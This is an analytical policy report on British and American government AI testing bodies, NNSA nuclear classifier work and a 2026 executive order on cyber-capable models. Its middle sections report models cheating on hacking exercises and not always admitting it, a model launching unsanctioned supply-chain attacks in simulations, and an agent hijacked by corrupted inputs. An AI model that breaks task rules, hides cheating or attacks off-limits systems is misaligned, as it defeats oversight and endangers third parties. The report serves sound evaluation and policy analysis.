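The institute's larger grant programmes have been for research outside security. In 2024 it offered £8.5 million for research on how society could withstand the effects of AI. In March 2025 the UK government announced the institute's first programme under its new name, a £5 million fund for security research, including the prevention of misuse. In July the government launched the Alignment Project, worth more than £15 million, for research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. Its backers included Canadian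 institutions, so not all of the money was British.

Three of the seven research areas that the institute gives as examples on its website concern the control problem: alignment, control, and autonomy, which covers a model's ability to copy itself or escape oversight. In March 2026 it published a way to measure whether AI agents can break out of the sealed environments where developers test them.

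In July 2026 the institute published a study of cheating. It had given five models hacking exercises with clear rules and looked for attempts to break those rules, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking a system outside the exercise. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, gives these rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
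| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, this means 60 of 475 runs. The models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked, and reading their written reasoning did not reveal every case. The institute warned against inferring an intention to deceive. It also thought the rates depended heavily on how a company trains its models, not just on how capable they are, which would mean developers can lower them.

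In a later study of the control problem, the AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra a cybersecurity test before OpenAI released the model, and watched whether it would attack systems that were off limits. Other AI models simulated the whole environment. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the real targets rely on, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own safeguards were off, so the test measured the model's inclination rather than what would happen in public use.

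By November 2026 the institute was warning the prime minister about loss of control over AI. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that they were "highly uncertain" but thought AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their judgement that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted an international agreement on AI in 2027.

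Research on loss of control grew after the renaming, at least in published work and grants. The institute doesn't publish a breakdown of its £66 million by risk, so the change in loss of control's share is unknown. The security mandate may not have caused the growth. AI agents became far more capable in these years, and several had attacked real systems during tests, so the institute would probably have studied the same things without the mandate. The mandate may have had a subtler influence on which control problems it chose. Both the cheating study and the GPT-6 Astra study test for loss of control in hacking exercises. A cyber test would not find a model that slowly gains influence inside a company by giving its managers misleading advice, which would be just as much a control problem.

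### AI Now's criticism

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the renaming for a different reason. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to advanced AI for defence. She argued that such models are themselves a danger to national security, because hackers can exploit their weaknesses and adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would give these systems official approval before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators to stay out of partnerships with industry.

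The institute's side of the argument appears in the UK government's press release on the renaming, where Hogarth described the criminal misuse team and the closer ties to the security services as "the next stage" of work on risks that the institute had studied from the start. This answers the charge that the institute had changed course, but does little to address Khlaaf's point about independence. In the same press release, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, looked forward to the institute's evaluations of AI and to exploring how Claude could help British public services. The government was therefore negotiating with a possible supplier whose products its own institute tested.

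The published evaluations give little support to the charge of superficial scrutiny. The institute keeps reporting that it has broken models' safeguards, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to approve them regardless. But these are tests of commercial models, and Khlaaf was worried about defence. If the institute has helped the Ministry of Defence assess a military system, the results are probably secret, and her criticism remains untested for military systems, where it matters most.

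### How much the security label brought

The institute had most of what makes it effective before "security" entered its name. In 2023, the government committed the founding money, the yearly funding and the computing power, and the leading companies promised access. The institute has had no power to compel them under either name. Even its tie to GCHQ dates from the earlier taskforce.

The criminal misuse team and closer work with the defence laboratory can be credited to the renaming. The institute has also worked more visibly with the NCSC, for instance on how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Alignment Project also came after the renaming, but this fund for alignment research probably did not depend on the new name.

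The new name may have protected the institute's budget and its access to American companies. Days before Kyle spoke in Munich, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI race. An office with "safety" in its name might then have lost either one. The institute kept both through 2025, but it's hard to test whether the name was the reason, and the name did not prevent the American request in 2026 to withhold models.

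A better argument that security language is useful comes from 2023, when Sunak justified the institute partly by warning that terrorists could use AI to build chemical or biological weapons and that people might lose control of the technology altogether. These warnings probably helped raise the money, but the government then gave it to a science ministry.

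## The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre

The British institute's American counterpart also lost the word "safety" from its name in 2025, but it has had much less money and far more political trouble. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civil science agency in the Commerce Department. NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate companies.

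### Three names and two missions

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute after the president's 2023 executive order on AI, and published a strategy for it in May 2024. The Commerce Department based the strategy on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute was to study risks including those to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). National security was therefore one of several concerns from the beginning.

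Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In the statement, which CIO Dive quoted, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", even though the centre was about to concentrate on national security.

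The centre's third name came from a September 29 executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Trump told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

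The latest change affected the centre's vocabulary much more than its duties. Its current mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes it the industry's main point of contact in the government. The centre is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could endanger national security. It must concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for backdoors in foreign models.

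The centre's duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Both phrases date from June 2025, as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* shows.

These duties fit the subordination objection better than anything in the British institute's mandate. If a foreign government wanted to make American developers report dangerous incidents, the centre might know from its own tests that such reports would be useful and still have orders to oppose the rule as a burden on American companies. But a trade department with no interest in security could have written the same orders. They are evidence that the centre has a competitive mission, but only weak evidence that the mission came from treating AI as a security matter.

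The centre's duties no longer include public safety and individual rights. They do not mention loss of control either, and an official could read "demonstrable" as excluding a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated. In an opinion piece published a month later, Paulo Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a shift from reducing long-term risks to pursuing speed and global competitiveness.

The centre's work has been broader than its mission statement suggests. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety under Biden and still held that post in the summer of 2026. In October the centre's parent agency and the government's civil cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that the guidance is for agents that work on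 long tasks with little human supervision, and that an NSA centre helped with it. This is close to the control problem, which the mission statement never mentions.

The centre's next publication, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), was about misuse. It invited comments until February 2027 on how to measure "uplift", or how much more a person can do with a model than without it.

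### Money

The centre has about $15 million for 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the year. The other $5 million is half of a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for new technology in federal agencies. Reports that give the centre's budget as $10 million leave out the loan.

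A common error is that the centre received $55 million. Of that sum, $45 million was for other AI research at NIST.

The security mandate has brought the centre almost no extra money so far. The loan predates the renaming, and Congress had already allowed the safety institute up to $10 million in 2024. But the president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for the centre, of which $16 million is for expansion, including faster tests of the most advanced systems and more evaluations of Chinese models. The White House prepared the request before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so alarm about that model can't explain the proposed increase.

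IFP estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and at least $26 million a year to be useful. The estimate assumes salaries of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, but IFP thinks senior researchers would have to earn more. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does, the centre would get $850 million.

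IFP also pointed out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter, to make the sum look small. The comparison also exposes a weakness in the argument that putting security agencies in charge brings money, because a security mandate does not give an office in the Commerce Department access to the defence budget. Other agencies could pay the centre to run tests for them, but IFP regards this as a stopgap.

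### The bills in Congress

Two proposals would give the centre more money and a basis in law. The House Science Committee worked on the first in the last week of June 2026, and Transformer described both afterwards.

| Funding or proposal | Amount |
|---|---|
| Funding in 2026, including half the loan | $15 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
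| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's current duties into law, so that a future administration could not easily abolish the centre. It would also authorise $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted far more, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Congress would still have to appropriate the money before the centre could spend it.

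Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the more ambitious Great American AI Act. It would take the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and the centre would license independent auditors of AI models. The largest developers would need an auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft lost the support of most Democrats because it would also override state AI laws.

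When Transformer published its report, the first bill had not passed and nobody had formally introduced the second, although its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. Any bill that this Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

Some members of the committee have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon. They worry that the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth could conflict with the centre's job of ensuring safety. This argument for putting a security agency in charge has little to do with budgets or secrets, and assumes that such an agency would be more independent. It is plausible that the Commerce Department would put safety second, given the centre's orders on foreign regulation. But it doesn't follow that a security agency would be more independent, since the Pentagon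 buys AI and wants it to be powerful.

### Access to models

OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary agreements in August 2024 to let the safety institute test their major models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that both partnerships were still running in May 2026 under updated terms.

On May 5, 2026, the centre added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, as they sometimes do for the British institute.

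The new agreements also allow testing in classified environments. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce helps the centre with these tests. Its specialists come from agencies such as the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, and can take part in evaluations and comment on them. The centre's mission statement gives it the lead only in unclassified tests, so it relies on outside experts with security clearances, much as the British institute does.

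The safety institute set up TRAINS in November 2024, seven months before it was renamed. A civil office with a broad safety mission therefore already had a formal link to the security agencies, as well as access to two leading developers through the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements.

The three later agreements came eleven months after the renaming, but only weeks after Mythos Preview showed how good AI was becoming at hacking. Axios described them as part of a sharp change in a White House that had until then wanted rapid innovation without guardrails. That change explains the timing better than the June 2025 mandate does.

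The companies may also have liked dealing with a civil office that can ask for cooperation but not demand it. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* quotes Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, who called the centre "the right institutional home" for this work and stressed that it was voluntary. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced the company's agreement with the centre alongside one with the British institute.

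The centre's access did not extend to every agency. According to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend power grids, hospitals and other essential services, still could not use Mythos Preview weeks after its release. The Commerce Department also removed details of the May agreements from its website later that month, and Transformer reported that it gave no reason.

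### Tests of an OpenAI agent and a Chinese model

One of the centre's clearest successes with an American system involved an OpenAI agent that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. CyberScoop reported that work with NIST uncovered two unknown weaknesses in the agent. OpenAI's engineers at first thought these were "useless" to an attacker because other safeguards would block their use. The researchers then combined the weaknesses with a known technique for hijacking AI systems, which corrupts the information a model is working from.

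By combining these steps, a skilled hacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during the session and impersonated the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI thus learned of a flaw that its own staff had dismissed. Finding it took no secret knowledge, as in much of the British institute's work.

The centre's work on Chinese models is easier to examine, because it publishes long reports on them. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model. The centre downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, then gave it the same tests as several American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes these scores, in per cent:

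| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing attacks on software) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets the faulty version and the patch that repaired it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of possible steps the model achieves, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. As in the British tests, the American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off.

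GLM-5.2 did as well as the American models on the public science questions but far worse on PortBench, a private software test the centre created. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. A developer can tune a model to a published test, even by accident, so a government office with its own private tests can correct a company's claims.

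The centre judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing attack code without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can remove its safeguards.

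These results can serve both safety and competition. A hospital's security staff benefit from knowing that a free model will write attack code on request. The report's estimate of how far China lags and its figures for Z.ai's revenue and market value are more useful to officials who want to keep America ahead.

In July 2026 the centre and the British institute jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, on The Last Ones, the British simulation of an attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The two offices published the assessment four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights, which gave defenders a little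 warning.

The centre has changed what it publishes since it was renamed. In 2024 it and the British institute released joint reports on American models. To judge by NIST's list of its work, the individual models it has publicly assessed since June 2025 are Chinese, including systems from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The centre still tests American models, but outsiders mostly learn the results from the companies. Confidentiality may explain some of this, since anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, while American companies lend the centre models they have not yet released. Still, the centre now tells the public more about the faults of foreign models than about those of American ones.

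### Advice that nobody has to take

No developer has a legal duty to give the centre a model, fix a weakness it finds or delay a release. Other parts of the government can ignore it too. According to Transformer, the centre had little influence even when its own department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, although the centre appears to have tested one of them days earlier.

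Government purchasing could give the centre some indirect influence. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, the centre helps evaluate AI products before the government adopts them. This gives companies that want federal customers a reason to care about the results, although the buying agency still makes the decision.

The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became its head. The White House removed him after four days, partly, according to Transformer, because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

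Burns' successor was Chris Fall, who had held posts at the Department of Energy and in the White House science office. He resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Fall's departure may have had nothing to do with politics. Burns' removal is more telling, because a security mandate did not protect an expert whose former employer was out of favour. The centre needs people who know how the leading companies build their models, and many of those people have worked for one of these companies.

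### Whether the security mandate saved the office

The institute seemed at risk of closing in early 2025. Trump had revoked the executive order behind it on his first day back in office, and the administration left it out of the Paris summit that February. Yet it survived with its testing programme intact, and its supporters could reasonably conclude that this was because it could present its work as national security.

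This explanation fits the change in the centre's duties, which still cover cyberattacks and biological weapons but no longer cover public safety and individual rights. It also fits the 2027 budget request, in which the proposed expansion is largely for work with a security purpose, such as evaluating Chinese models.

There are other good explanations. When the change was announced, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie also described the new centre as continuing the institute's core mission. Companies had a practical reason to want it, since voluntary testing by a single federal office is less burdensome than regulation by fifty states.

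An early draft of the announcement also makes it less likely that the word "safety" was the problem. Five days before the renaming, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration planned to keep "Safety" in the title and give the office largely the same responsibilities. Officials had apparently decided to keep the institute before they settled on its name. Security may still have been their reason for keeping it, because the institute was already testing for security risks under Biden.

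Records of the decision would be the best evidence, but nobody has published any. If Commerce Department papers from early 2025 showed that officials had planned to close the institute and that defence or intelligence agencies had talked them out of it, the case for the security mandate would be strong. If AI companies had persuaded them instead, the office would owe its survival to its usefulness to industry. The duties it kept serve both the security agencies and the companies.

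## Nuclear weapons scientists testing AI models

The British and American institutes didn't need secret knowledge to find most of what they have published about AI models. Testing models on nuclear weapons is the clearest exception, and the strongest argument for using experts with security clearances. In the United States, many of the specialists cleared to see weapons designs work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and its laboratories. The NNSA is the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear arsenal and tries to keep others from building one.

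### Why a developer can't mark the test itself

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and its successor of 1954, created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of the material inside them. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call this information "born secret", and the rule applies even if the person who worked it out has never had a government job.

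In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the law it had relied on is constitutional. Officials have also classified private companies' research. The Federation of American Scientists reported that a former head of the Energy Department's classification office remembered this happening to laser fusion research at KMS Fusion in the early 1970s.

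Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* applies the law to language models and argues that a developer could well be liable if its model explained how to build a bomb, even if the model had only combined public sources. The Energy Secretary could also subpoena the model's output. No court has tested this, and the outcome is hard to predict because the *Progressive* case ended without a final ruling.

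Suppose a developer's staff ask their model to solve a problem in warhead design and it gives a confident two-page answer. A wrong answer might do no harm, but a correct one would be a serious problem for the company, and its staff don't know enough to tell which they have. Hiring a retired weapons designer wouldn't solve this, because the designer could not lawfully tell colleagues without clearances which parts were correct. The company can't write an answer key either, since the key would be Restricted Data.

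The law doesn't require soldiers to guard nuclear secrets. FAS's *Security Classification of Information* recounts that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept the strict secrecy of the wartime bomb project but transferred control from the Army to a commission of five civilians. But that commission also built the bombs, and the knowledge has stayed with agencies that build them.

### From classified testing to a filter

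The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its experts red-teamed the model by trying to get it to reveal information that could help somebody make a nuclear weapon. They worked in a top-secret computing environment, where Anthropic believed no leading AI model had been used before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet too.

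After a year of this work, the agency wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. To avoid giving away secrets, it kept the list at a level of classification that it could share with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email, and announced it in August 2025.

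Neither side could test the classifier on its own data, because the NNSA had to keep secrets and Anthropic had to protect users' privacy. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the results against the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

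The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so every mistake was a missed harmful prompt. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. If *h* is the harmful share of the prompts, then 0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* is about 0.73. That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts if the total was close to 300.

Eighty harmless conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would still get all 80 right about one time in twenty. In real use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. If Claude had 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear matters for every ten dangerous ones, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 100 false alarms alongside nine or ten correct ones.

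The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's traffic. After events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Those catches are better evidence than the artificial test, but Anthropic gave no detection rate for real traffic.

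Anthropic has offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This kind of filter can't protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

The NNSA supplied knowledge that Anthropic could not have bought or worked out for itself, but it didn't need authority over Claude to do so. The NNSA decided which knowledge could leave classified settings, and a weapons agency can hardly give up that decision. Anthropic decided whether to use the classifier and on how much traffic, which a civil regulator could also decide.

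### The 2024 division of labour

In October 2024 President Biden set out which agency should test for which danger. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, divided the work as follows:

| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | US AI Safety Institute | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, through the NNSA | Energy Department, through the NNSA |
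| Chemical and biological | US AI Safety Institute | A plan, then a pilot project at the Energy Department |
| Systems acting autonomously | US AI Safety Institute | None in the public text |

Agencies had to send the civil institute their results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, and the institute was the main channel for telling a developer that a model could seriously harm the public. Nuclear risk was the only area in which a weapons agency led both kinds of testing.

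The memorandum required the NNSA to finish its first evaluation of a leading model within 30 days of receiving it. The agency was to test models as it received them and, where appropriate, retest them after changes that might make them more dangerous. The Energy Department was to report its findings and any needed corrections to the president every year.

The agency was also interested from the start in using AI for its own work. In the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, said the government should "evaluate its potential impacts and harness AI" for nuclear missions. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced that it had used AI to develop Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle, faster and more cheaply than usual.

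National advantage and AI safety mostly coincide when it comes to nuclear secrets. A country with nuclear weapons gains nothing when a chatbot teaches others to make them, so the NNSA can pursue national advantage and still want a good filter. This case is therefore a poor test of the objection that security agencies would subordinate safety to national advantage.

### What happened in 2026

A conflict outside the NNSA did affect its work. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. At the time, Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, one of the NNSA's weapons laboratories, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications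 for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses" of the company's technology.

The dispute did not involve the classifier, and an order to stop using Claude does not clearly cover testing it. There seems to be no public record of whether the tests stopped. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the NNSA, but it would need the agency to judge a new model or update the secret knowledge behind the indicators.

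In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that Anthropic held a top-secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon's vetting agency had granted after 18 months. The work with the NNSA depended on trust that had taken years to build, and the president put it in doubt in an afternoon over a military contract. This gives the subordination objection some support, but it would give much more if it were clear that testing had stopped.

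Biden's division of labour lost its legal basis on June 5, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25. The new memorandum's public text doesn't assign anyone to test models for nuclear risk, though a classified annex, promised within 90 days, may do so. The memorandum also directs security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly go against its policies. It allows exceptions of up to a year for purposes including "test and evaluation arrangements", so the government can keep testing the models of a company it refuses to buy from.

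*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by two former officials who disagree about how much this changed. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the new approach brings testing "in-house" after Biden had sent it through a civil standards body. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change.

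Horowitz is more accurate about the testing that NSPM-11 describes. That testing mostly concerns whether AI systems are reliable enough for soldiers and spies to use, including whether a model will obey an intelligence officer. NSM-25 had already left this to the agencies using the systems. Testing whether a model would help a stranger build a bomb is a different job.

Part of the old division of work on dangers to the public survives under other documents. The Commerce Department's centre still leads unclassified tests, and Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The Energy Department still has the nuclear knowledge, regardless of who has the formal assignment. But the duty to send results to the civil office within 30 days ended when NSM-25 did, so the agencies may now learn things that the civil testers are never told.

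### Biology has fewer secrets

Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires virologists and microbiologists more than people with security clearances. Scientists have published the genomes of many dangerous viruses, including smallpox, and journals describe laboratory methods in detail. Much of the remaining difficulty lies in practical skill, which university and company scientists also have. No law automatically classifies new biological discoveries, so a developer can usually hire experts, write an answer key and discuss the answers with its staff.

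A company can use public information to write rules about chemical weapons, but it could not write equally specific rules about warhead design that way. Anthropic trained another set of classifiers on rules written in ordinary language, under which Claude should help with college chemistry but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted substances under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists them publicly. The first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%.

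Governments have some relevant biological secrets, such as results from old weapons programmes and intelligence about who is trying to obtain a pathogen. These could help testers decide which dangers to take most seriously. NSM-25 planned classified tests for this reason, but called for safeguards so that others would not mistake them for "offensive capability development". A weapons agency that studies how AI could help someone start an epidemic may alarm other governments, even if its purpose is defensive. A civil institute that publishes its methods is less likely to do so.

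The difference matters because AI help may be more dangerous in biology. Someone with a perfect bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely, while much of the equipment for biology can be bought commercially. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. That is the company's own account, and it can't show how many attempts went unnoticed.

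### Loss of control has no answer key

The NNSA could judge Claude's answers because its scientists already knew the right ones. Nobody, including people with security clearances, has comparable answers for judging whether an AI system will resist correction. The people who know most about this work at the companies, universities and nonprofits that train and study these systems. NSM-25 stated that much of the scientific expertise behind modern AI was "concentrated in the private sector", and it assigned tests of autonomous behaviour to the civil institute.

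Security agencies could still help. They have isolated computer networks where researchers could study a dangerous model, and long experience with people who behave well only when watched. They also need AI that does what they tell it. NSPM-11 makes research on "controllability" a priority and defines it as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which comes close to the control problem. The research is supposed to serve the agencies' missions, but a method for correcting a military system might also work on a commercial one.

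A method for detecting a deceptive model would only help the public if the companies training commercial models could see it. Secrecy about warheads protects people because the knowledge is dangerous, but a detection method is mostly useful to defenders, and researchers need to attack each other's methods to find out whether they work. Some details may need protection, for instance so that a model can't learn how a particular test works from its training data. But developers can keep a test private without making it a state secret, as the Commerce Department's centre does with its software tests.

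## Executive Order 14409 and the move of model testing to the National Security Agency

In the spring of 2026, two parts of the American government were testing leading AI models. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, had agreements with five developers. Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA was testing Anthropic's Mythos. Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the job of judging how dangerous a model's hacking ability is.

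### The dispute before the order

In May, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, proposed a new centre for evaluating AI models under the director of national intelligence. His White House office, which coordinates cybersecurity policy, was also drafting a plan for the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Commerce officials resisted the intelligence centre because they already had their own testing office.

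The dispute may also explain why the Commerce Department removed the announcement of its May testing agreements from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page showed an error message within a week. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Washington Post's sources attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House and described relations between Commerce and the president's security aides as a knife fight.

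Uren wanted the intelligence agencies to help assess models but not to take full responsibility for it. Companies worry that their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and the NSA has no special knowledge of biology.

The order did not create Cairncross' centre. It gave the judgement about hacking to the NSA and a leading role in the rest to the Treasury, whose secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken up banks' fears about Mythos. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Cairncross soon thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was too slow. The order therefore strengthened a civilian finance ministry as well as an intelligence agency.

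### The order, clause by clause

Much of the order concerns defending computers against hackers. Section 2 directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, which can include covered frontier models. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. Section 4 calls for prosecutors to prioritize crimes in which people use AI to break into computers.

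Section 3 covers testing and gave agencies 60 days, until August 1. Under section 3(a), the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They also set the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The order gives the Commerce Department a say in designing the process but does not list it among those the director consults.

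The phrase "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, judging each model against it, or both. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to include the final decision on each model, which is the usual reading. Developers learn the results only "as appropriate".

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's early release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. It can work with officials to choose these partners, who may receive the model well before the public does.

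Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising a mandatory licence, clearance or permit to develop or release a model. This limit applies only to section 3, so it does not stop the government from using other powers to block a release. Ten days after the order was signed, the government used export-control law to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two models.

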